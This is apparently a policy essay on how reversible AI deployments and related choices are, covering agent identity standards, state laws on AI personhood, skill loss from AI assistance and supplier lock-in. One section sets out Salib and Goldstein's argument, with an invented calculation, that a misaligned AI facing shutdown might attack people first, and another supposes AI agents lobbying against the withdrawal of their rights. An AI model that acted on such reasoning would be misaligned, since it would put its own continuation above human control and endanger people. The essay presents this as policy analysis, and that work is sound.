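The basic email protocol dates from 1982 and let senders put any address in the "from" line. After spam and fraud became serious problems, engineers developed three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which together test whether a message came from the domain it names. All three existed by 2012, but many senders didn't use them until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring them for bulk mail. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% that year. The checks verify only the domain, so a fraudster who registers a convincing new one can still pass them all.

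Internet routing had a similar weakness. Since 1989, networks have used the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and at first nobody could verify these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally diverted the site's traffic worldwide for about two hours. Holders of internet addresses can now publish signed records of which network may announce them, and by May 2024 these records covered half of the routes for IPv4, the older type of address. But networks can use these records to check only where a route begins. BGPsec, a standard for checking the whole path, has existed since 2017, but hardly anyone uses it.

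Signed records are useful as soon as an address holder publishes one and some other networks check it, while BGPsec needs every network on the path to take part. If networks adopted BGPsec independently, a path through four of them would have about a 6% chance of full protection at 50% adoption and a 66% chance at 90% adoption. Delegation between agents has the same weakness. If a traveller's permission passes through four firms and one of them drops the record, the airline can't trace the permission back to the traveller.

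Engineers published the first version of IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, in 1995 because the existing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Thirty years later, slightly fewer than half of Google's users connected through IPv6. The move has been slow because the two systems can't communicate directly, so networks that adopted IPv6 still had to support IPv4 to reach everyone else. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made the change less urgent.

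| System | Missing at first | Added later | Still not in general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Any check on the sender | Checks on the sending domain | Proof of which person sent a message |
| Routing | Any check on announcements | Signed records of where a route begins | Checks on the whole path |
| Internet addresses | Enough addresses for every device | Address sharing, then IPv6 | Networks that no longer need IPv4 |

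Developers can therefore add safeguards late, especially if the first adopters benefit or a few large companies can require them. Google and Yahoo had so many users that bulk email senders couldn't ignore their rules. Phone makers, payment networks or large retailers might similarly force agents to identify themselves, but those companies would decide which forms of identification to accept.

### The dispute over early identity rules

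Supporters of early identity rules argue that anonymous agents make abuse easy. One person could run thousands of agents that pretend to be independent customers or voters, and their victims would have nobody to pursue. Chan and colleagues add that businesses may be more willing to deal with an agent if they know someone is responsible for it.

They also give a reason to act soon. In early 2025 agents struggled with websites designed for people, so a company could attract them to a separate channel that was easier to use and require identification there. Once agents can use ordinary websites just as well, their owners have little reason to accept the identification requirement.

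Privacy is one of the main objections to identifying agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to attack. From 2007 South Korea required users of large websites to verify their real names before posting. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the following year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. Ending the requirement could not make the stolen data private again. This is a reason to identify agents only for particular uses, such as large payments, and to keep the owner's name with a body that releases it only when the law requires.

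Identity rules could also entrench large companies. If every agent needed an identifier from an approved issuer, Google and Microsoft would have an advantage because so many people and businesses already log in through them. Certificates can also mislead people. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites carrying the well-known TRUSTe privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. But shared protocols can help smaller competitors. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that they spare businesses from building custom connections, which makes it easier to choose between AI suppliers.

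People who prefer to wait can point to how much A2A has changed. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. A law that prescribed A2A's 2025 message format would have been out of date within a year, but one requiring that merchants can find out who authorised a purchase would still make sense.

Even good identity rules would not reduce most structural risk. Chan and colleagues set aside diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. An economy could have perfect records of what every agent did and who authorised it, even as people made fewer of the important decisions. Identity rules make limits on AI easier to enforce, but someone still has to decide what those limits are.

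### Which choices can change later

Developers can probably keep changing technical details such as message formats, login methods and approval screens. An A2A card can list addresses for both old and new versions of the protocol. MCP's developers can add extensions without changing the core. They also now have a formal process for retiring features, with at least 12 months' notice, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026).

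An optional extension may still achieve little. A developer could add a field for the traveller's spending limit, but the other firms in the chain would not have to fill it in or check it, so it might go largely unused, as BGPsec has.

Control over who issues identities is probably harder to change, although the history of web certificates suggests that the issuers themselves can be replaced. Browsers use certificates from approved organisations to check that a website is genuine. After hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011 and created false certificates for Google and others, browser makers stopped trusting it, and it soon went bankrupt. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began issuing free certificates in 2015, became the largest issuer. But Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla still largely decide which issuers browsers accept. Verisign has also kept control of the registry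 for .com addresses, which it has run since 2000 under a contract that normally renews.

An agent's reputation could also tie its owner to one issuer. If the booking agent had completed 50,000 bookings under one issuer's identifier, switching to another issuer could mean starting again with no record. A rule could let owners take the identifier and its history with them. Since 2003, US mobile operators have had to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switch operators. A similar rule for agents would be easier to adopt before issuers earned much from customers who couldn't leave.

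Missing records are the hardest problem to reverse. If nobody records who authorised an agent's decision in 2026, a better protocol in 2028 won't help a court establish who did.

### What to settle early

Early action looks most worthwhile for requirements to keep records of who authorised important actions, let owners move their agents' identifiers, and give outsiders a say in which issuers count. Waiting is better for message formats and detailed permission systems, which are still changing every few months. The history gives little support to relying on a crisis, since 16 years passed between the YouTube incident and signed records covering half of those routes. It gives more support to adopting safeguards before powerful companies can block them, because today's standard-setters could later profit from controlling identities. The bulk-mail rules of 2024 also suggest that a few large buyers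 or payment companies could quickly spread a good rule or a bad one.

The March 2027 version of MCP will show whether its developers have standardised delegation to agents and whether they have made any of it compulsory. Researchers could then run a yearly test in which agents try to buy the same refundable ticket from 100 merchants, using an identifier from a large issuer, one from a small issuer, or none. They could record which purchases succeed and whether each merchant can later tell who authorised them. If merchants increasingly reject small issuers, large issuers are gaining control over identity and early rules are urgent. If merchants accept many issuers and can trace more purchases each year without any legal requirement, governments can wait.

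## Whether legal capacities given to AI agents could be withdrawn

A record of who authorised an AI agent's purchase helps a court only if the law makes someone responsible for the purchase. At present, the responsible party is always a person or an organisation. Some legal scholars want AI agents to be able to own property and make contracts themselves, while several US states have passed laws to prevent this. If a legislature granted these powers and later wanted to withdraw them, it would have to take them from agents that already had lenders, tenants and suppliers.

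### What "personhood" combines

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. The dominant one counts anything with legal rights or duties as a person, which already includes companies, ships and towns. The other treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. The bundle theory is more useful for questions of timing, because a legislature could grant an AI system one capacity, or withdraw it, without changing the rest. People who argue about AI personhood often assume instead that a system must have every legal capacity or none.

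| Capacity | The usual position in US law |
|---|---|
| Making contracts | An agent can conclude a contract, but it binds the person or company using the agent |
| Owning property | An agent can control an account or digital wallet, but can't legally own what is in it |
| Suing and being sued | Only people and organisations can do either on an agent's account |
| Holding office in a company | Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, requires directors to be human |
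| Protection from harm | Damaging an AI system can wrong its owner, but not the system |

Contract law has dealt with automated systems for about 25 years. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, and a uniform law in force in every state except New York, let software form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The contract binds whoever used the software. In a Canadian case decided in 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a chatbot that had given a customer wrong instructions for claiming a bereavement discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

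The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for software to get most of these capacities without new law. In articles from 2014 and 2015, Bayern described a founder who sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that makes the company follow an AI system's decisions, and then leaves. The company then has no human members, but it can still own property, make contracts and sue. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would allow this arrangement, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

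### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. The law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022 keep their status, so even this law did not remove capacities from entities that already had them.

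Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which bars every part of the state's government from granting or recognising personhood in AI, land, plants, weather and several other things. It defines personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so the ban might also stop a court from holding an AI agent itself liable. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Liebman points out that North Dakota's 2023 law, which some lists include among these bans, only defines "person" and prohibits nothing.

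Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). It will probably lapse with the present legislature, since WCPO reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed another ban, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (WUKY, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

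Some of these laws had little to do with AI at first. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* groups Utah's law with efforts in Florida, Ohio and Idaho to stop local governments from giving legal rights to nature. But several sponsors have worried about accountability. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to blame a human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Tennessee's sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026)). In 2022, for example, the Chinese games company NetDragon gave a program the title of chief executive at one of its subsidiaries.

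Denying personhood to AI may not solve this problem, because the company in Bayern's scheme is already a legal person. Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI operates, and that the state should repeal it. Ohio's proposed rule against AI leading companies would deal with such companies more directly.

### Contract and property rights as a reason to cooperate

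In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that some of these capacities would make people safer. They expect that, by default, human-level AI systems will pursue long-term goals that differ from people's. If people can shut down such a system whenever they like, and the law protects nothing it has, it may do best by attacking first. People who foresee this have a reason to strike first too. A promise not to harm AI systems wouldn't help much, because the systems would have little reason to believe it. Regular trade would give both sides something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring basic lawsuits over harm. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that companies and nation-states already have such rights.

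Suppose an AI system gains 3 units a year from trading with people and could gain 20 from an attack (the numbers are invented). It values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Trade that continues indefinitely is then worth 30, so the system prefers to trade. If there is a 10% chance each year that lawmakers will cancel its rights, trade is worth only about 16, and the system prefers to attack. It prefers trade only if the yearly chance of cancellation is below about 6%.

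According to this argument, rights that lawmakers can easily withdraw provide little safety. A guaranteed payment of 10 on cancellation would raise the value of trade to just over 20, enough to restore peace, but it would also make cancellation more expensive. The argument holds only if AI systems have lasting goals that property can serve and gain more by trading with people than by replacing them.

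Peace would not prevent gradual disempowerment either. If AI agents owned 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half after about 30 years without breaking any contracts.

### Bundles of duties, and the danger of liability shields

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose giving each kind of AI its own bundle of rights and obligations. Maritime law lets people sue a ship and have it seized, which helps when its owner is abroad or unknown. An ownerless agent could similarly be held liable for the damage it causes. An AI "elder" that connects a community with its past might instead need people to have duties towards it, as they do towards a river with legal status. In either case, people would need a reliable way to find and contact whoever represents the AI, as with a registered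 company. But an agent can't pay damages without money, so even one with mainly duties might need insurance or a limited right to hold funds.

In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making machines legal persons, after the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for robots. They warned that people would use the machines' legal status to escape their own liabilities, and that protecting machines could leave people less protected. They cited the International Tin Council as a precedent, which governments had set up with its own legal personality. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and British courts ruled that its creditors couldn't sue the member governments.

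Compulsory insurance would reduce this danger, but an agent's owner could buy the insurance. As long as an agent has an owner, giving it personhood adds little that ordinary liability law can't provide. The argument for separate capacities is therefore strongest for agents that nobody owns or controls, and lawmakers might prefer to prevent such agents from existing.

### How governments have taken powers back

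American states faced a similar problem with companies. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth College by rewriting its 1769 charter. The Supreme Court stopped it in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), ruling that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. But Justice Joseph Story noted that a legislature could reserve the power to change a charter when granting it. States began to write this power into new charters and general laws.

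A state that had reserved the power to repeal a company's charter could use it to end the company, but not to cancel its debts or property rights. In 1872 Massachusetts repealed the charter of a small freight railway in Boston and let another company take over its tracks. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1882) because the state had reserved that power in 1831. The Court added that the railway's property and existing contract rights survived for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors.

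Expiry dates have also ended powerful institutions. The first Bank of the United States had a 20-year charter, which lapsed in 1811 after renewal failed by one vote in the House and by the vice-president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. President Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second bank in 1832. The bank then got a charter from Pennsylvania and stayed open until 1841.

Legal status granted by a court can be lost much faster. On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand in northern India declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons, with state officials as their guardians. The state government objected that the rivers crossed its borders and that flood victims might sue the officials. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July. Few people lost anything, because nobody had lent the rivers money or signed contracts with them.

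New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal status in the same year, but as part of a settlement with Māori that included NZ$80 million in redress. Parliament could repeal that law, but doing so would break an agreement that the river's Māori communities had sought for well over a century.

### An agent that owns a warehouse

To see what withdrawal might involve, suppose a state lets AI agents own property and make contracts from 2028. An agent with no human owner buys a warehouse, rents out space in it and spends the profits on computing. In 2033 the legislature withdraws both capacities. By then the warehouse is worth $5 million and the agent has $500,000 in cash. The agent owes a bank $3.5 million, secured by a mortgage on the warehouse, and its tenants have paid $300,000 of rent in advance. A maintenance company expects to make $200,000 from the rest of its contract with the agent.

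If the agent has a year to sell the warehouse at full price, it can pay all $4 million of these claims and have $1.5 million left. If it must sell within weeks and gets only 60% of that price, the bank takes the $3 million from the sale and is still owed $500,000. The agent then has $500,000 in cash to cover the remaining $1 million of claims, including the bank's, so each gets 50 cents on the dollar.

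| Who loses | Loss after a rushed sale | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $250,000 | Against the agent's funds, or against the state for disrupting the loan |
| Tenants | $150,000 of rent, and perhaps their space | Against the agent's funds, or against the buyer if the leases survive |
| Maintenance company | $100,000 | Against the agent's funds |
| Visitor injured before 2033 | Compensation, if no money is left | Against an insurer or a responsible human, if the law required one |
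| The agent | Everything it owned | None, unless it can still sue over the withdrawal |

Claims against the state might well fail, because American courts now often uphold a law that disrupts contracts if the law is a reasonable way to serve a public purpose. The outcome of the agent's own claim is harder to predict. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but it is unclear whether courts would apply this to an AI system's property, and a state legislature couldn't settle that question by itself.

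Even after an orderly sale, someone has to receive the last $1.5 million. A company's surplus goes to its shareholders, but this agent has none, so the law would have to name a recipient in advance, such as the developer, a charity or the state. That recipient would then have a financial interest in whether the agent was closed.

Withdrawal would be harder with more agents. If 100,000 of them had loans like this one, banks would have $350 billion at stake and a strong reason to lobby against withdrawal. The agents could hire lobbyists too, since they would have money and the power to make contracts.

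### Designs that leave a way out

A legislature that wanted to experiment with giving AI agents legal capacities could prepare from the start to withdraw them. It could keep a public register of which agents existed, what they owned and who had lent them money. Some agents might hide funds in cryptocurrency wallets, so the law could allow only registered agents to enforce contracts in court. This would also depend on merchants being able to identify agents reliably.

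An expiry date would limit how much people came to rely on an agent. If the warehouse agent had held a five-year licence and been barred from signing contracts that outlasted it, the maintenance company would have had no later profits to lose. The bank would have wanted its money back by 2033, so it might have lent less or charged more. Wyoming already uses a narrower version of expiry. Since 2021 it has let software on a blockchain help manage companies, and such a company dissolves if it takes no action for a year.

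A $1 million cap on assets would have kept the agent from buying the warehouse. But ten agents could each buy a share, so the cap would have to count agents under common control together. New York tried both an expiry date and a cap in 1811, when it let manufacturers form companies that lasted 20 years and raised at most $100,000. States later abandoned limits like these. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933 that the leading industrial states did so mainly because companies could avoid the limits by incorporating elsewhere. The second Bank of the United States had made a similar move when it took a Pennsylvania charter. One state's limits on AI agents might fail for the same reason.

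Withdrawal would be easiest if a human or company were legally responsible for each agent. The injured visitor would have someone to sue, and the warehouse could pass to a new owner without a rushed sale. The law would have to ensure that the responsible party had enough insurance and real control, because someone can hold such a role in name only. In the 1990s residents of Sark, a Channel island of about 600 people, held thousands of directorships in companies that other people ran. But if the responsible party can take the agent's property at any time, the agent's rights are worth little to it, which removes Salib and Goldstein's reason for granting them. This matters little for ordinary trade, where nobody is relying on those rights to keep the peace.

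### Refusal can last too

Refusing to give AI any legal status could also become hard to reverse. The Regulatory Review's essay criticizes the state bans for having no expiry date or scientific review. It proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI's mental states has materially changed. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

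The bans are legally much easier to undo than a grant of property rights, because they are ordinary statutes that a later majority can repeal without disturbing any loans or leases. A court could also strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Repeal could be politically difficult. AI systems would remain property, so the companies that owned them would have a reason to resist limits on their use, and the systems themselves could not vote or sue. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Enslaved people clearly had interests, while it is uncertain whether AI systems do. But the case shows that the law can protect owners' investments even when lawmakers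 accept that the ownership was wrong.

If AI systems have interests, they may need protection from harm more urgently than they need property. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making them legal persons. A similar law for AI would put duties on people, and legislators could amend it without leaving any lender unpaid. It might be compatible with Utah's ban, though Ohio's bill would make it harder to justify because the bill declares all AI systems nonsentient. Taking property from an AI system with interests could also wrong the system if it had come to rely on that property.

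### Reserve the power first

These precedents support waiting before granting property and contract rights, since agents can already trade on behalf of people and a refusal is easier to reverse than a grant. They also support a few early steps. The law that first grants an agent legal capacities can reserve the state's power to amend or end them, but adding that power later could be difficult, as *Dartmouth College* showed. Before banks start lending to companies without human members, the state should also decide whether to allow such companies. Lawmakers who refuse AI any legal status can set a date now for reviewing that decision.

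It seems especially valuable here for lawmakers to secure safeguards before AI agents and their lenders can block them. It also seems valuable to look for places where a small change could have a large effect, because one sentence in a general law allowed Massachusetts to repeal charters it granted decades after the law passed. Relying on a crisis to prompt action seems worse, since a sudden withdrawal would force rushed sales, which do creditors the most damage.

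A small trial would provide better evidence. If a state licensed a few agents for a fixed term, researchers could record what happened when the licences ended. Withdrawal would look practical if creditors were paid in full within a year and few agents moved to another state. It would look much harder if lenders successfully lobbied for renewal. States could also require each company to report whether a human controls it. If thousands of companies had no human in control by 2030, AI agents would in practice have many of these capacities, though no legislature had decided to grant them.

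## How reversible today's AI deployments are

Most AI in use today owns nothing, and an organisation can usually cancel it within a day. If an AI agent owned a warehouse, a state that wanted to close the agent down would first have to deal with the agent's bank and tenants. Even with today's AI, going back to the old way of working may be much harder than cancelling the AI, because the people who knew how to do the work may have left or forgotten, or their successors may never have learned.

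### Five questions

Five questions give a rough idea of how reversible a decision to deploy AI, or to delegate work to it, will be:

1. How long would reversal take?
2. What would it cost?
3. Which skills or records would be missing?
4. Whose consent would it need?
5. Are copies of the system or its output out of reach?

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) uses a similar test. It calls a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. But combining these costs into a single total can hide the obstacle that prevents reversal. An office with plenty of money and its partners' consent still can't return to human checking if nobody there can do it. The overall rating should therefore match the worst answer, not the average.

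Managers should also consider stopping a system separately from repairing the harm it caused. An agency can switch off a faulty benefits system tonight but may need years to find and repay the people it harmed. The answers also change over time, so a manager should answer the questions for today and again for three years from now. If the later answers are much worse, the decision deserves more care at the start.

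### What researchers have measured about lost skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of the examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

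The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as an early signal that needs testing.

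A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error included a fall of roughly five percentage points.

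Longer reliance may do more damage. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Other experiments test whether people learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, according to Anthropic, which is worrying because people need debugging skills to check code an AI system writes.

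Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 people practised with or without AI and then tried three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. Among the AI users, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used it.

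AI can also improve unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took tests without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

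People therefore seem to lose skills in some settings, but this is far from automatic. None of these experiments followed people through years of daily use, which matters most for reversibility.

### What the models predict

Researchers have used mathematical models to fill this gap, and the results in this part are all simulated or theoretical.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models a person's skill and the share of work they delegate to AI. In the model, practice builds skill, and does so faster in someone who already has some. Delegation reduces practice and lets skill fade. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. With the learning and forgetting rates Park and colleagues fitted to international school mathematics scores, someone who always delegates half of their work settles at a skill level of about 0.70, where 1 is full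 skill. At 70% delegation the level is 0.30, and at 80% it is 0.04.

In the full simulation, skill falls steeply once AI reaches about 85% of expert human ability, and it then recovers very slowly because people with almost no skill learn slowly. When AI is at 90% of expert ability, skill settles at 0.159. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, equivalent to one workday a week, nearly doubles this to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40% raises it to 0.528.

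Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it. They treat the finding that 38% of pilots failed a test as a 38% loss of ability, which isn't the same thing. By their own benchmark comparison, AI crossed the threshold in 2023, yet nobody has measured a sudden collapse of skill in any profession. Such a collapse could take years to appear, so its absence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

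Some regulators already require people to practise their skills regularly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules set a fixed amount of practice, whereas Gan and Gan want organisations to work out how much skill they would need if their automated checks failed.

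In their simulation, a better automated checker can leave an organisation worse prepared for such a failure. With a fairly weak checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent one, it catches 99.3% in normal times but only 21.5% when the checker fails, because it has stopped paying for practice. The organisation foresees the loss of skill, but practice brings little benefit while the checker works so well.

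Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If an organisation loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, it must start with about 37% more skill than it needs, so an office that needs ten capable checkers would have to keep 14. Reviewers can also become more suspicious in an emergency. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the excellent checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start.

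Competition can reduce checking further. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each person does better by accepting AI output unchecked, but everyone would do better if all of them checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten firms rely on one another's reports. A firm that stops checking saves 3 in staff time, and its errors cost every firm, including itself, 0.5. Each firm therefore gains 2.5 by stopping, whatever the others do. But if all ten stop, each saves 3 and loses 5 to errors, which leaves it 2 worse off than if they had all kept checking.

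In Hila's account, this can become lock-in. Careful firms fall behind faster rivals and give up checking too, and people who no longer check lose the ability to judge the output. A minority of careful users might keep checking, and rules on disclosure and audits could make checking worthwhile again. Hila has no data on how common this is, but the argument is a reason to look at skills across a whole industry as well as within one firm. As in the audit office example, a firm that has lost its skills can hire only from rivals that have kept theirs.

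### Switching suppliers and sunk costs

Even an organisation that has kept its skills may find changing suppliers expensive. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing these models would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

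The warning has a precedent from 2020, when Congress told small telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE and provided $1.9 billion to help. The money was about $3 billion short, and Congress didn't provide the rest until December 2024. AI models should be easier to replace than telephone equipment, because a company can often send the same request to a different model. Repeating the customisation and testing it did for the old model is likely to take longest. A company that keeps its test cases and training data separate from the model will have less to repeat.

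A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In August 2024 the company Runway removed a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from its Hugging Face page, but other people had already uploaded copies. A developer can stop updating a model, and a government can forbid companies to use it, but neither can delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

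Computing contracts tie up far more money. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments give the companies a reason to keep finding uses for AI, though they don't oblige anyone to use it in a particular way.

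### Reversals that have happened

Organisations have reversed some AI decisions quickly. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The staff's union challenged the cuts, pointing out that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew them.

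These reversals were fairly easy because many people can do customer service work and new staff learn it in weeks. The bank also reversed its decision before most of the staff had left.

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A district can do this quickly because its teachers still know how to teach without AI. It can also lift the restriction later, as New York did in 2023 when it unblocked ChatGPT after about four months. But a school has little control over what students do at home, and a ban doesn't by itself restore any learning they have missed.

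### Deployments built in stages

A deployment can also include opportunities to stop it. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after they are made for the next 400 patients, and check a weekly sample from then on.

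If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The pilot should be easy to reverse at any stage, since doctors elsewhere still treat acne every day. A similar pilot would be harder to reverse if it covered most of a specialty's work, because doctors would get less practice as supervision loosened.

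*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money at once but ties the firm to a system that may become outdated. A pilot earns nothing immediately, but the firm learns how to use AI and can still choose not to deploy it. In one example, the firm expects AI to become 80% more capable. If a system installed now can use only a fifth of that improvement, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If it can use four-fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Deploying and piloting are worth the same when the system can use about 48% of the improvement.

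Faster progress can justify delay here, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If the firm expects AI to become 140% more capable, and its system could use only a fifth of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.726 and deployment 0.016. Tewari also wants firms to decide in advance which pilot results would lead them to deploy and which would lead them to stop.

Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the numbers aren't estimates from real companies. The model also leaves out the loss of staff skills and harm to outsiders. Including them would usually strengthen the case for a pilot, since most staff would keep practising their skills while it ran.

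### Five current decisions

The table applies the five questions to typical versions of each decision. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Decision | Time | Cost | Skills or records missing | Consent needed | Copies out of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant for an experienced team | Days to stop, perhaps months to regain speed | Slower work | Debugging practice, knowledge of code the AI wrote | Employer | None that matter | Easy at first |
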